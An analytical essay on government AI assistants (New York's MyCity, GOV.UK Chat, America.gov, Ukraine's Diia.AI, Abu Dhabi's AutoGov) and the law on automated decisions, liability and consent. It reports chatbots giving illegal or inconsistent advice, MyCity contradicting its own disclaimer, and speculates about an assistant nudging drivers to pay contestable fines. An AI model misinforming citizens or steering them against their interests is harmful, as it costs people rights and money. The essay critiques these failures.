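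German law limits in advance which decisions can be automated. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement in the case. A machine could therefore charge a fee fixed by a published tariff, if a law allowed it to, but an official would have to decide whether to waive the fee for hardship or to waive interest like Mr Pintarich's.

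Section 24 of the same Act requires an authority using automatic means to consider relevant facts from the citizen that the automated process would miss. The authority would find this difficult if its form had no space for such facts or its assistant ignored them. Under section 43, an administrative act takes effect with the content that the authority communicates to the citizen, so a German court would probably start with the text of the letter. The authority could correct an obvious slip or try to withdraw the act, but the rules on withdrawal take account of the citizen's reliance on it.

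Section 35a limits which decisions a machine may make but does little to ensure that those decisions are correct. For example, a language model can misread a payslip even when the law allows only one right answer.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

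When a citizen reviews and approves an application, the citizen has chosen to apply, so Article 22 has little bearing on that step. It matters when the system then grants or refuses the application with no official involved. It may also matter when officials make the final decision but nearly always follow the assistant's finding that someone is ineligible. That finding could itself count as an automated decision, by the reasoning the EU's Court of Justice used in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

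The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR with rules that allow more automated decisions, though they keep tighter limits for sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, so an official who approves every case unread would not satisfy the test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the EU's Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, which would make it read less like a ban.

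### Designing an assistant that people can correct

The confirmation screen should include any details the assistant inferred. But under the American rule, adding that screen takes away a right the citizen would otherwise have. A department can make up for this by promising a short correction period that applies even to people who confirmed, whether the citizen or the assistant made the mistake. It could put this promise in its terms of service without waiting for legislation, except for acts it has no power to reverse, such as a final divorce order. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, is similarly drafting contract terms for businesses because new laws will take time.

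Reporting a mistake should take one step. The American Act and the UN convention both require prompt notice to the other party, but a citizen may not know which office to notify. The assistant should record the time, state that the citizen did not intend the transaction, and send the report directly to the body that holds the register. If one request led to several filings, the citizen should be able to withdraw one and leave the others in place.

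The audit log has to keep the citizen's own words next to the record the assistant sent. Without both, nobody could tell whether Ana typed the wrong company or the assistant chose it, and her rights may depend on which happened. The log should also show what appeared on the confirmation screen and whether a person or another program approved it.

For acts that the state issues, the operator should decide before launch which powers the assistant can exercise and which need an official. The assistant can calculate interest under a fixed formula, but it should pass a request to waive the interest to an official, along with any unusual facts the citizen gives. Before a letter goes out, the software should compare it with the official's recorded decision. In *Pintarich*, this check would have compared a letter announcing a final payout with a note that the waiver was still under consideration.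 If an official has not yet decided, the letter should state this next to the amount due, so that the citizen knows before paying.

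## Assistants that answer but do not act: New York City, GOV.UK and America.gov

Most governments have so far not let their assistants file anything, which avoids the problem of undoing a filing. New York City, the British government and the US federal government each launched an assistant that answers questions from official web pages and leaves the citizen to fill in the form. A common way to build such an assistant is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of pages for relevant passages and a language model writes its answer from them. The New Zealand government used this method in a pilot that drew only on selected government websites.

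An information service is much easier to launch than one that files forms. It uses pages the government has already published and rarely needs to identify the user. Transactions require a verified identity and the agreement of every department that keeps a register to connect its systems. Officials also saw providing information as a low-risk way to win the public's trust. Kevin Kim, then New York's commissioner for small business services, called the city's chatbot a "baby step" into AI.

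### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams's administration released the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported how it had answered ordinary questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told them businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also told them landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website correctly stated that this has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

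Answers to the same question also varied. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and got a flat no. When the reporters asked the same question twice, they got two replies that differed sharply from his. The city may have been changing the system at the time. Either way, an official who had checked one answer could not assume the next person would get the same one.

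The city left the chatbot online. Adams promised to fix it, and his chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. A new, more prominent notice described the chatbot as a "beta product" and warned people to double-check its answers and not to use them as "legal or professional advice". The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

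According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city later improved some of the chatbot's answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for budget cuts, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, about 22 months after the first reports of its errors.

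Reporters and their readers had found those errors, and the city had no independent office where a misled shopkeeper could complain. A law passed in 2025 requires one, with the power to assess agencies' algorithms and set up a process for complaints and corrections. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

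### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in public for much longer before launching it. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app.

Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Accuracy by this measure rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Many of the answers that failed had dealt with only part of the question, so the 10% failure rate is not the share of answers that stated a false rule. The published figure doesn't separate incomplete answers from false ones, or trivial faults from serious ones. A missing exception can do as much damage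 as a false statement to someone about to send a form.

The assistant did not answer some questions. GDS noticed that people phrased questions in ways the assistant could not answer with confidence, so it let the assistant ask clarifying questions. The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79 in every 100 questions within its scope received an accurate answer.

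GDS also reported that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 responses. The assistant's safeguards blocked all 508 attempts to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate replies. That is reassuring about deliberate abuse, but most wrong answers will go to people who asked honest questions.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the assistant to the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, and its performance matched the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). At the pilot's rates, more than a thousand answers would have fallen short of the GOV.UK standard. Many more people could use the assistant, since the app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's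 *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

On launch day, GDS wrote that the assistant "does not attempt to provide advice", but the UK government's announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool*, promised "clear, reliable answers" and suggested questions such as "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" "Would I get it?" is a request for advice about one person's circumstances. The assistant can reply with the general conditions and a link to an eligibility checker, but someone who asked about herself may well read the reply as a judgment on her own eligibility.

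*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes three screens that people see when they first open the assistant. The screens explain what the assistant is for, that AI can make mistakes, and how GDS uses the conversations. Every answer links to its source. This is better than New York's approach because GDS designed the warnings before launch and tested them with users. But a warning shown at first use doesn't help people tell which answer is doubtful weeks later. Users also told GDS that the assistant seemed more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, which may make them less inclined to check its answers.

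### Britain's plans to go further

In December 2025 the Government Digital Service (GDS) announced that it was exploring "simple transactions" through GOV.UK Chat, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and ways to pass people on to a department's own staff or digital service. It invited departments to join the experiments. A year later, GDS has not published a date for transactions. In the late November 2026 version of its roadmap, it promises "agentic answers" by March 2027. The model will work through several steps and can guide the user to a fuller answer, but it will not carry out transactions. The roadmap also mentions further abilities "over time".

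The employment assistant that GDS built with Anthropic is a separate, more ambitious project. Anthropic says it guides people through government processes with individually tailored support. It was also meant to remember earlier conversations so that jobseekers could stop and resume without re-entering their information, and AI News (2026) reported that users would control what it remembered. A screenshot in the Government Digital Service's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* shows career recommendations with a step-by-step plan for each. These recommendations are advice, even if the young person still has to send the application.

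In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray told Parliament on 16 March 2026 that the pilot would conclude soon and that an evaluation would follow. The November roadmap describes a first pilot, with people aged 16 to 24, in the past tense, but gives no figures for accuracy or for how many participants went on to apply for a job or a course. Without those results, it is hard to judge whether a national rollout from late 2027 is realistic.

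### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. It uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites, and links to the official pages behind each answer. It can explain how to apply for a passport but cannot submit the application. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot, and Google is helping power it*, reported that forms, applications and renewals should follow in 2027.

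The executive order that set up America.gov gives the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until late December, to tell agencies how to connect to the site, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year but excludes tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies. People will sign in through Login.gov, the government's existing identity service, and the site must not create a central system of records on Americans. The ban on central records protects privacy, but it could make mistakes harder to trace unless each agency keeps a log that investigators can match with other agencies' logs.

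Even now, some uses of the site come close to advice. People can upload a letter from an agency and ask questions about it. If someone uploads a refusal of benefits and the assistant misreads the appeal deadline, they could lose the right to appeal even though the assistant filed nothing. The site advises visitors to double-check important information, but people who upload a letter probably don't understand it well enough to check the assistant's answer against it.

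Answers can also change without warning. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election on launch day, the assistant replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. Before President Trump had finished speaking at the launch, it had begun refusing "political questions". An operator could change an answer about Medicare just as quickly, perhaps to correct an error. Someone who had acted on the earlier answer would then need proof of what it said, which may be hard to get because the site lets people ask questions without an account.

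### Who bears the loss

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

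Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. That reasoning weakens the disclaimers on MyCity, GOV.UK Chat and America.gov, which all ask people to check answers against official pages. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company that had put a clear warning beside the answer might have done better.

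Kim alluded to the airline's trouble at a panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government." He was talking about trust, but the remark was also nearly right about the law, because American courts very rarely hold a government to its officials' bad advice.

The leading case is *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. The old rule stopped the pension after two consecutive years of high earnings, but in 1982 Congress changed this to one year. When Richmond was offered overtime as a school bus driver in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel office whether he could accept it without losing his pension. The office told him the old rule and gave him an out-of-date official form that confirmed it. He took the work and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

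The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and the law gave him no pension for those months, so an official's mistake could not entitle him to one. The majority also worried that agencies would give people less information if they were liable for what their staff said. The Court did not hold that bad advice could never bind the government, but it noted that it had reversed every decision it had reviewed that found the government bound.

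Richmond had acted carefully and had a government document to support his claim. Someone who relied on a chatbot's reply about Social Security would have an even weaker case. The Court's fear that liability would discourage governments from providing information has some merit, since a city facing damages for every wrong answer might have closed its chatbot within a week. But in New York, closing it would have been better, and a rule that puts the whole loss on the citizen gives the operator little financial reason to find its own errors.

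Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, examined this problem in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), before agencies adopted large language models. They studied the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a fixed series of questions and then tells them, for example, whether they can deduct an expense. They use "simplexity" to describe guidance that presents complicated law as though it were simple, without pointing out what it omits. They found that such answers can depart from the law, so taxpayers may claim too much or give up money they were owed.

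They also found that taxpayers who rely on wrong advice are not equally protected. A wealthy taxpayer can pay for a professional's written opinion, which may protect against penalties if the position is wrong. Users of the agency's free tool get no comparable protection, although they are the least able to spot a mistake. A language model probably makes this worse, since its answers sound as if someone had considered the user's own situation.

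British law is somewhat more generous in practice. Departments can make discretionary payments to people who lost money through official mistakes, and an ombudsman can recommend such payments. But the citizen has to complain and show what the assistant told them.

### Is answering safer than acting?

The usual argument for starting with assistants that only give information is that a person must still carry out the transaction. This protects against some errors. An assistant without the power to file cannot open the wrong client's case and end a marriage, as the solicitors' employee did in *Williams*. Citizens who fill in the form themselves also see its questions and warnings, which may contradict what the assistant told them.

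The protection is weakest when the citizen has no reason to doubt the answer. Suppose a driver who has moved asks whether updating the address on a driving licence also updates the vehicle's log book, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The driver updates only the licence and never sees a form that could reveal the mistake. The result is the same as if an assistant with power to file had changed only the licence.

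A wrong "no" is even harder to catch. If an assistant leads a pensioner to believe she doesn't qualify for Pension Credit, she makes no claim and no official ever looks at her case. A claim can be backdated by only three months, so if she learns the truth a year later, she loses about nine months of payments. An assistant that prepared her application and sent it for a decision would have served her better, even if it interpreted the rules no more accurately.

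Responsibility also changes when the citizen, rather than the assistant, files the form. If the citizen relies on a wrong answer, the filing is still the citizen's own act. The American right to cancel an erroneous record would rarely help, because the citizen will normally have approved a summary before filing. When an assistant files the form, the operator at least has a record of what it sent.

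Information-only assistants are clearly safer for acts that can't be undone. For everyday matters, their safety advantage is smaller than their operators tend to assume, and nobody has measured it well. GDS tested accuracy, speed and trust, but the number of people who filed something wrong, or failed to claim, after a bad answer would be a better guide to the risk. GDS could estimate this number by contacting a sample of consenting users a few months later, which would be worth doing before the same model is allowed to submit forms.

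### What an assistant should disclose

The assistant should disclose the limits of the specific answer it gives, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every answer and doesn't help the user judge this one. If the pensioner asks whether she would get Pension Credit, the assistant should give the main conditions and then tell her that it can't tell whether she qualifies because it hasn't seen her income or savings. It should add that only a decision on a claim will settle the matter, and that waiting to claim could cost her money. If it has left out exceptions, it should say so and link to them.

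The citizen also needs to know whether the department will stand by the answer. Usually it will not, and the assistant should say so plainly, and name an office that can give a firmer answer, before the citizen does anything with serious consequences. A department can sometimes offer more. In 2021 the IRS announced that taxpayers who reasonably relied in good faith on its published answers to common questions would not face certain penalties, even if it later changed the answer, though they would still owe the tax. A similar promise for an assistant's answers would be consistent with *Richmond*, provided the law lets the agency waive the penalty, because it would not pay anyone a benefit that Congress has not authorised.

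Such a promise is of little use to people who cannot prove what the assistant told them. In 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, drew on Blank and Osofsky's research to recommend that agencies let people obtain a written record of these exchanges, with the date and time. For a language model, the record should also show the version of each page the answer relied on. The operator could also use these records to notify people who received an answer it later found to be wrong, if they had signed in and agreed to this.

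Finally, the operator has to test whether the assistant's replies agree with its notices. New York City warned business owners on the chatbot's page not to rely on it for professional advice, but the chatbot told them they could. Asking the chatbot "Can I rely on this?" in a few dozen different ways after every change to the model or its instructions would have quickly exposed the contradiction.

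## Ukraine's Diia.AI: one request, one transaction

Diia is Ukraine's app and web portal for public services. Diia.AI, the chat assistant that the Ministry of Digital Transformation added to the portal, has been carrying out transactions since September 2025. It explained services, much as GOV.UK Chat does, but could also complete one of them. According to GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world’s first government AI agent*, people could request an income certificate in the chat and receive the official document.

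The mobile app followed on 14 May 2026. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) announced three more services: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and payment of traffic fines. By late September the assistant could also fetch a person's credit report.

The rollout has been slower than the ministry first suggested. Dmytro Ovcharenko, a technical director at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, said in its *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025) that 20 services account for 70% of all requests in Diia, and that the assistant would start with the ten most popular. A year after the launch, it could complete about five. The slow pace has probably made the assistant safer, because each request leads to one transaction and leaves little to interpret. A certificate repeats information already in a register, and the offence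 and amount of a fine are already set.

### Ordering a credit report

A credit report lists a person's current and past loans and the lenders who have checked their credit history. People use it to spot errors or loans that somebody else took out in their name. To get one in Ukraine, people used to have to find the website of the credit bureau UBKI, log in and type in their details.

Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's head of AI, describes the new process in the 24 Канал column *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* ("From a digital to an agentic state", 2026). The user types "Get my credit history", and the assistant checks whether a free report is available. If the user has already had this year's free report, the assistant tells them when they can order the next one. Otherwise it takes the user's verified tax number, sends the request to the bureau and returns the report to the chat as a PDF.

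The verified tax number is the best part of this design. The user doesn't type it, so a typo can't produce a request about a stranger. The language model presumably doesn't supply it either, since Diia has already identified the user at sign-in. This gives users the same protection as people handling their own divorce in *Williams*, where the portal let them open only their own case.

Kyslyi mentions no confirmation between the user's message and the request to the bureau. He writes that information is sent to the bureau only at the user's direct request, so the message seems to serve as both instruction and approval. That is enough for most people, but the order uses up the year's free report, and the user typed the message before seeing that term. Someone who orders a report out of curiosity in February may regret it in June, when a debt collector writes about a loan they don't recognise.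 A message such as "Has anyone borrowed money in my name?" is also less clear than Kyslyi's example, because it could be a request for the report or a question about how to find out. Asking "This will use your free report for this year. Shall I go ahead?" before placing the order would solve both problems.

### Paying a fine

When a driver receives a fine, the assistant sends an unprompted chat message with a payment link. The message shows the amount, date and details of the violation, as Veronika Dovhaniuk reports in *Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application*. According to Komersant's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*, the driver then reviews the details and presses the pay button, and a receipt arrives in the chat.

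The table sets out who does what in each service.

| Service | Who starts it | What the citizen does | What the assistant does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income certificate | Citizen | Asks for it | Produces the certificate and puts it in the citizen's account |
| Residence certificate | Citizen | Asks for it and selects the adult or child | Produces the certificate in the chat |
| Credit report | Citizen | Asks for it | Checks eligibility, sends the tax number and request to the bureau, returns the report |
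| Traffic fine | Assistant | Reviews the fine and presses "pay" | Sends the notice and link, then the receipt |

The ministry's launch announcement mentions no electronic signature for any of the three mobile services. Users approve a finished transaction only when it involves a payment, which is sensible. Letting users select who a residence certificate is for is also good design. A parent who asks for "my child's certificate" ticks one or more names, so the assistant doesn't have to guess which child.

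Diia may later drop the pay button. According to a headline linked in another column by Kyslyi, РБК-Україна's *Епоха AI-агентів* (August 2026), the AI in Diia will be able to pay fines itself. If that means paying without the user tapping each time, Ukraine will face the questions about standing consent that Abu Dhabi's AutoGov already raises.

Kyslyi also wants people to be able to type "I've moved to another city" and have the assistant work out which services they need and in what order. A single request would then lead to several transactions. The example of the British driver who asked to update an address showed how easily an assistant could miss one of them or add one that the person didn't want. Treating the request as approval would no longer be adequate, because the citizen would make it before the assistant had worked out the list of transactions.

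### Masking and guardrails

Diia.AI uses Google's Gemini, a commercial language model that runs in the cloud. According to the OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, the ministry combines the cloud service with its own secured computers and keeps data from state registers out of the cloud. Kyslyi adds that Diia masks personal data before a request reaches the cloud model.

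Neither source gives an example, but masking generally works by substitution. If a user writes "I'm Olena Bondar, get my credit history", software on the ministry's side might replace the name with a placeholder such as "PERSON_1". The model then returns the command for requesting a credit report without receiving the user's name. Software inside Diia restores the real details and sends the request.

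Masking works well for tax numbers, which have a fixed format, but less well for what people volunteer in conversation. "I'm the only doctor in my village and my husband has left me" contains no number or name, yet the neighbours could identify the writer. Masking also doesn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong transaction. If the model mistakes a question for an order, the system restores the person's real name and submits a transaction they didn't ask for.

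The second safeguard, guardrails, covers two different controls. The OECD describes a filter that blocks harmful or suspicious messages from users. Kyslyi describes limits on what the agent may do, which block unauthorised requests. The filter would help against someone trying to trick the assistant, but it wouldn't stop an unclear request from an honest user. The limits on action matter more for binding transactions, but Kyslyi doesn't explain whether conventional software enforces them or they are only instructions to the model, which would be much weaker. He writes that the agent must be "100% safe", but he is stating an aim rather than reporting a test result.

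Users can mark a reply as effective or ineffective and explain why, and the OECD reports that the ministry uses these ratings to fine-tune the assistant. Ratings are a poor way to find wrong transactions because users may not notice an error until later. For example, a person may mark a reply as effective on the day an income certificate arrives, then learn from the bank a week later that the certificate covers the wrong period.

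### How many people use it

The ministry often publishes usage figures, but they are hard to compare. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant on the portal and it had delivered just over 6,000 certificates. So at most about 3% of users had obtained a certificate. Nearly all the others had presumably asked questions, or had tried to get a certificate and failed.

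The mobile version reached far more people. In *Міф про вибори в "Дії" та нові сервіси на літо* (2026), an interview with the same outlet's Ukrainian edition, РБК-Україна, deputy minister Valeriia Koval said it had 100,000 users in the first 24 hours and almost 2 million after about two weeks. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reported the ministry's count of 3 million in the first month. In November the minister, Oksana Ferchuk (Ферчук, 2026), wrote in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* that the assistant had helped 3.7 million people in her ministry's last 100 days. It is unclear how many of them were among the first 3 million.

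None of these figures shows how many fines people paid through the chat or how many mobile certificates the assistant issued. If the portal's ratio held on mobile, 3 million users would have received about 90,000 certificates. The real number could be much higher, because the mobile version offers more services and people may open it for a particular purpose.

The ministry doesn't appear to have published an error rate for Diia.AI or any independent test of it, so the public can't tell how often the assistant chose the wrong service, how often a payment was misdirected or how many people complained. Britain's GOV.UK Chat has a published accuracy figure, even though it doesn't submit anything for users. The ministry has called Diia.AI an open beta since the launch. That label would justify some mistakes, but the justification would be more convincing if the ministry reported what it had learned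 from them.

Someone who finds a mistake may have trouble reaching a person. RBC-Ukraine reports that AI handles more than 90% of support inquiries about digital public services, and that staff handle only complex cases. A wrongly issued certificate might count as complex, but a second program would probably have to classify it that way before the citizen could reach staff.

### When the state collects through its own assistant

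The state has a conflict of interest when its assistant notifies a driver of a fine. It imposes the fine, receives the money and runs the assistant, which lets the driver pay with one tap. Paying is also the only response the ministry describes in its announcement. Nobody has shown that the ministry designed the message to raise revenue, and the ministry itself may not gain anything from the fines.

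The announcement does not mention a discount for prompt payment or a right to contest the fine, or explain whether paying affects that right. If the chat message also omits this information, drivers have to find it elsewhere before deciding, and with such a convenient link they have little reason to look.

The driver needs this information whatever the Ukrainian rules are. If payment ends the right to contest, as it does for a parking penalty in Swansea, the driver should know before tapping the link that it leads to an irreversible step. If payment leaves that right intact, the driver should know that too, because someone who fears losing the right to appeal might delay paying and let the debt grow. If there is a discount with a deadline, the driver needs to know the date and whether a challenge pauses the deadline, as it does at TfL. A driver who doesn't know about the pause might pay a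 doubtful penalty to avoid losing the discount.

Komersant mentions that the service also handles cars registered to someone else. When several people share a car, a user may see a fine for another person's driving, so the notice should make clear whom the fine names and what the user would admit by paying it.

The stakes are likely to rise. In August, РБК-Україна's *За перевищення штрафних балів позбавлятимуть прав* (2026) covered a proposal for penalty points that could cost drivers their licences. The points attached to a small fine could easily matter more than the amount shown on the payment button. The Diia app, as distinct from the assistant, is also starting to collect more kinds of payment. Мінфін's *У «Дії» з’явиться більше інформації про судові борги та штрафи* (2026) reported in October that the app would receive data for paying court fines, court fees and debts under court orders.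 Tax debts should follow this winter, according to 24 Канал's *У «Дії» взимку запустять три нові послуги для українців та іноземців* (2026). If the ministry connects those payments to the chat in the same way, people will be able to settle debts with one tap that they might otherwise have disputed.

### What a loyal assistant would disclose

A lawyer whose client received a fine would ask whether the client did it, then explain the deadline and what paying would give up, before handing over a payment slip. An assistant acting for the citizen should meet a modest version of that standard. Before the payment link, it should state the amount due now and later, the last day to contest, and how paying affects the right to contest. It should also link to any evidence, such as a camera image. The option to contest should appear next to the option to pay, at the same size.

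There is a good case for a simpler message. Most drivers who get a fine probably deserved it and want to be rid of it. Long legal notices go unread, so they protect nobody. Mentioning appeals prominently could encourage hopeless ones, which would take up officials' time and might cost drivers a discount. The assistant could also get the law wrong, as New York City's chatbot did for months when advising business owners. A model that improvised an explanation of appeal rights could do more harm than a bare link to an official page.

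These reasons justify keeping the message short, but not leaving out the one fact that could change the driver's decision. Two sentences would be enough: "You can contest this fine until 14 June. If you pay it, you can no longer contest it." (The second sentence would have to match Ukrainian law.) Reading them would delay drivers who want to pay by about three seconds. Lawyers should write the text in advance and the software should insert the date, so that the model can't paraphrase it.

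The assistant's duty is harder if the driver replies, "But I sold that car in March." A loyal assistant would stop offering the payment link, explain that the sale may be grounds for challenging the fine, and direct her to the office that decides. It need not judge whether she would win. An assistant built to complete payments might instead tell her that the fine is still outstanding and offer the link again.

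To check whether the chat's design affects whether drivers contest fines, the ministry could compare how often they contest fines sent through the chat with how often they contest similar fines sent by post. A lower rate in the chat would be a reason to try a version with a "contest" button and see whether successful challenges increased. It would not prove that people were paying fines they didn't owe, since app users may differ from other drivers. A body that receives none of the money from fines, such as an ombudsman, would be the best one to approve the wording.

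### Offers, applications and automatic awards

The ministry also plans to have Diia approach people about money the state could give them. Ferchuk said in August that the state already knows, for example, whether someone is studying or has a particular social status, and could use this to suggest programmes open to them. Finance.ua's *«Дія» сама пропонуватиме українцям доступні їм держпослуги* reported that the first such service was due by the end of 2026. Ferchuk thought ordinary push notifications might be intrusive, so her team would test other formats. According to InternetUA's *Від військових сервісів до ШІ* (2026), she also said the ministry still had to gauge how the public would react to the idea.

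Diia.AI has been sending people unprompted messages about fines since May, while the equivalent service for benefits was still a plan in August. This may be because a fine is a single record with a known amount, while working out someone's eligibility for a benefit means combining several registers and applying rules to them. Still, citizens who hear from the assistant only when they owe money will find it hard to believe that it acts in their interest.

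Koval's example is a family with a newborn. After the parents register the birth, the assistant works out which support they can get and offers them eMaliatko, a combined service for new parents. The offer itself has no legal effect. If the parents don't want it, it may briefly distract them and perhaps make them uneasy about how much the state knows. That unease can be serious, because a message on a shared phone may reveal the baby to people in the household whom the parent had not told.

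An application is different because it contains statements to the government in the citizen's name. If the parents accept the offer, the assistant should show them the completed form, including whatever it took from the registers, and wait for their approval. Registers can be out of date. A student who dropped out last month may still appear as enrolled, and if she accepts an offer of student support without seeing that entry, she could have to repay the money.

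*Держава більше не чекатиме заяв* ("The state will no longer wait for applications", 2026) describes a longer-term concept that the ministry presented in June, in which AI would award payments and services without an application. This could help the people who need support most, who are often the least able to fill in forms, and someone who never applied can't have made a false statement. An automatic award is probably better than even the best-designed form for a flat payment that every family with a newborn receives. It is less suitable for benefits that depend on facts missing from the registers or that rule out another benefit the family might prefer. Because the citizen has approved nothing, the state should bear the consequences of any mistake. The notice should show the facts behind the award and let the citizen correct them or decline the award, and the state should not demand repayment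 from someone who had no reason to suspect an error.

A less visible risk is that once Diia starts telling people what they are entitled to, many who get no offer will assume they are entitled to nothing. A family whose records are incomplete, perhaps because the war forced them to move, could miss a payment this way, like the British pensioner who believes a wrong "no" and never claims. The assistant should therefore make clear that its suggestions cover only what is in the registers, and anyone should be able to ask for a full check or apply without waiting for an offer.

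## Abu Dhabi's AutoGov: consent given once for future transactions

Diia.AI acts only when a user asks for something or presses a button. In Abu Dhabi, part of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), residents can approve a series of transactions in advance through TAMM, a government app that offers more than 1,100 public and private services. In October 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025), which runs TAMM, added a feature called AutoGov that renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine health appointments in the background.

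AutoGov relies on standing consent, meaning that a user gives permission once and it covers later transactions of the same kind. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) quotes Ruba Al Hassan, a director general at the department, on how this works for car registration: "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it."

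Al Hassan says that using AutoGov is optional. A case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, explains that users first set their preferences, and AutoGov then acts without a new request each time. This prior consent is easy to miss in Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026), which reported that AutoGov pays what people owe "without being asked".

### How much one consent covers

AutoGov detects when a licence is about to expire, checks whether the holder is eligible to renew it and coordinates the government bodies involved. Wesam Lootah, who heads digital government at the department, described this process to Yovchev (2026) in *TAMM & AI in Government*.

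Renewing a car's registration can involve several decisions. Aisha Al Marzouqi, a TAMM official, told the newspaper Al Bayan (2026) that owners once had to deal with more than 12 services and procedures, including paying fines and choosing insurance. Now they tell TAMM they want to renew, and it finds the car, shows any fines and lists insurers to choose from. In her account, the owner is present and makes the choices. If AutoGov did all of this alone, a single "yes" to renewal would also let it choose an insurer and pay fines the owner might have contested. Fines would be hard to exclude from that consent because the UAE government's *Registering vehicles* lists paying all of them as a condition of registration.

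According to the launch statement, users can "set preferences, customise automation" and a dashboard will remind them of upcoming tasks and deadlines. The statement doesn't mention a spending limit, a way to cancel, a refund for a mistaken renewal or a warning before each payment. The app may explain these to people who sign up, but this information is important enough to be public.

Neighbouring Dubai was more specific about the automatic car renewal it introduced in 2018. According to Gulf News' *Now, have your vehicle registered automatically*, owners put money into an electronic wallet, choose a renewal date up to 90 days before the registration expires, and set how much the service may pay in fines. Fines on their other cars don't block the renewal. TahawulTech adds that the service notifies them that the renewal is under way and confirms the fee. This service needed no AI, and its limits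 are easy to understand because an owner who puts 500 dirhams in the wallet cannot lose more than that.

### For and against letting it run

People forget renewal dates, and forgetting can be expensive. Britain's vehicle agency, the DVLA, made this argument for automatic payment in *Set up a Direct Debit to tax your vehicle today* (2023), part of a campaign against tax evasion. An owner who lets vehicle tax lapse and does nothing about it is fined £80, and the car can be clamped or crushed if the fine goes unpaid.

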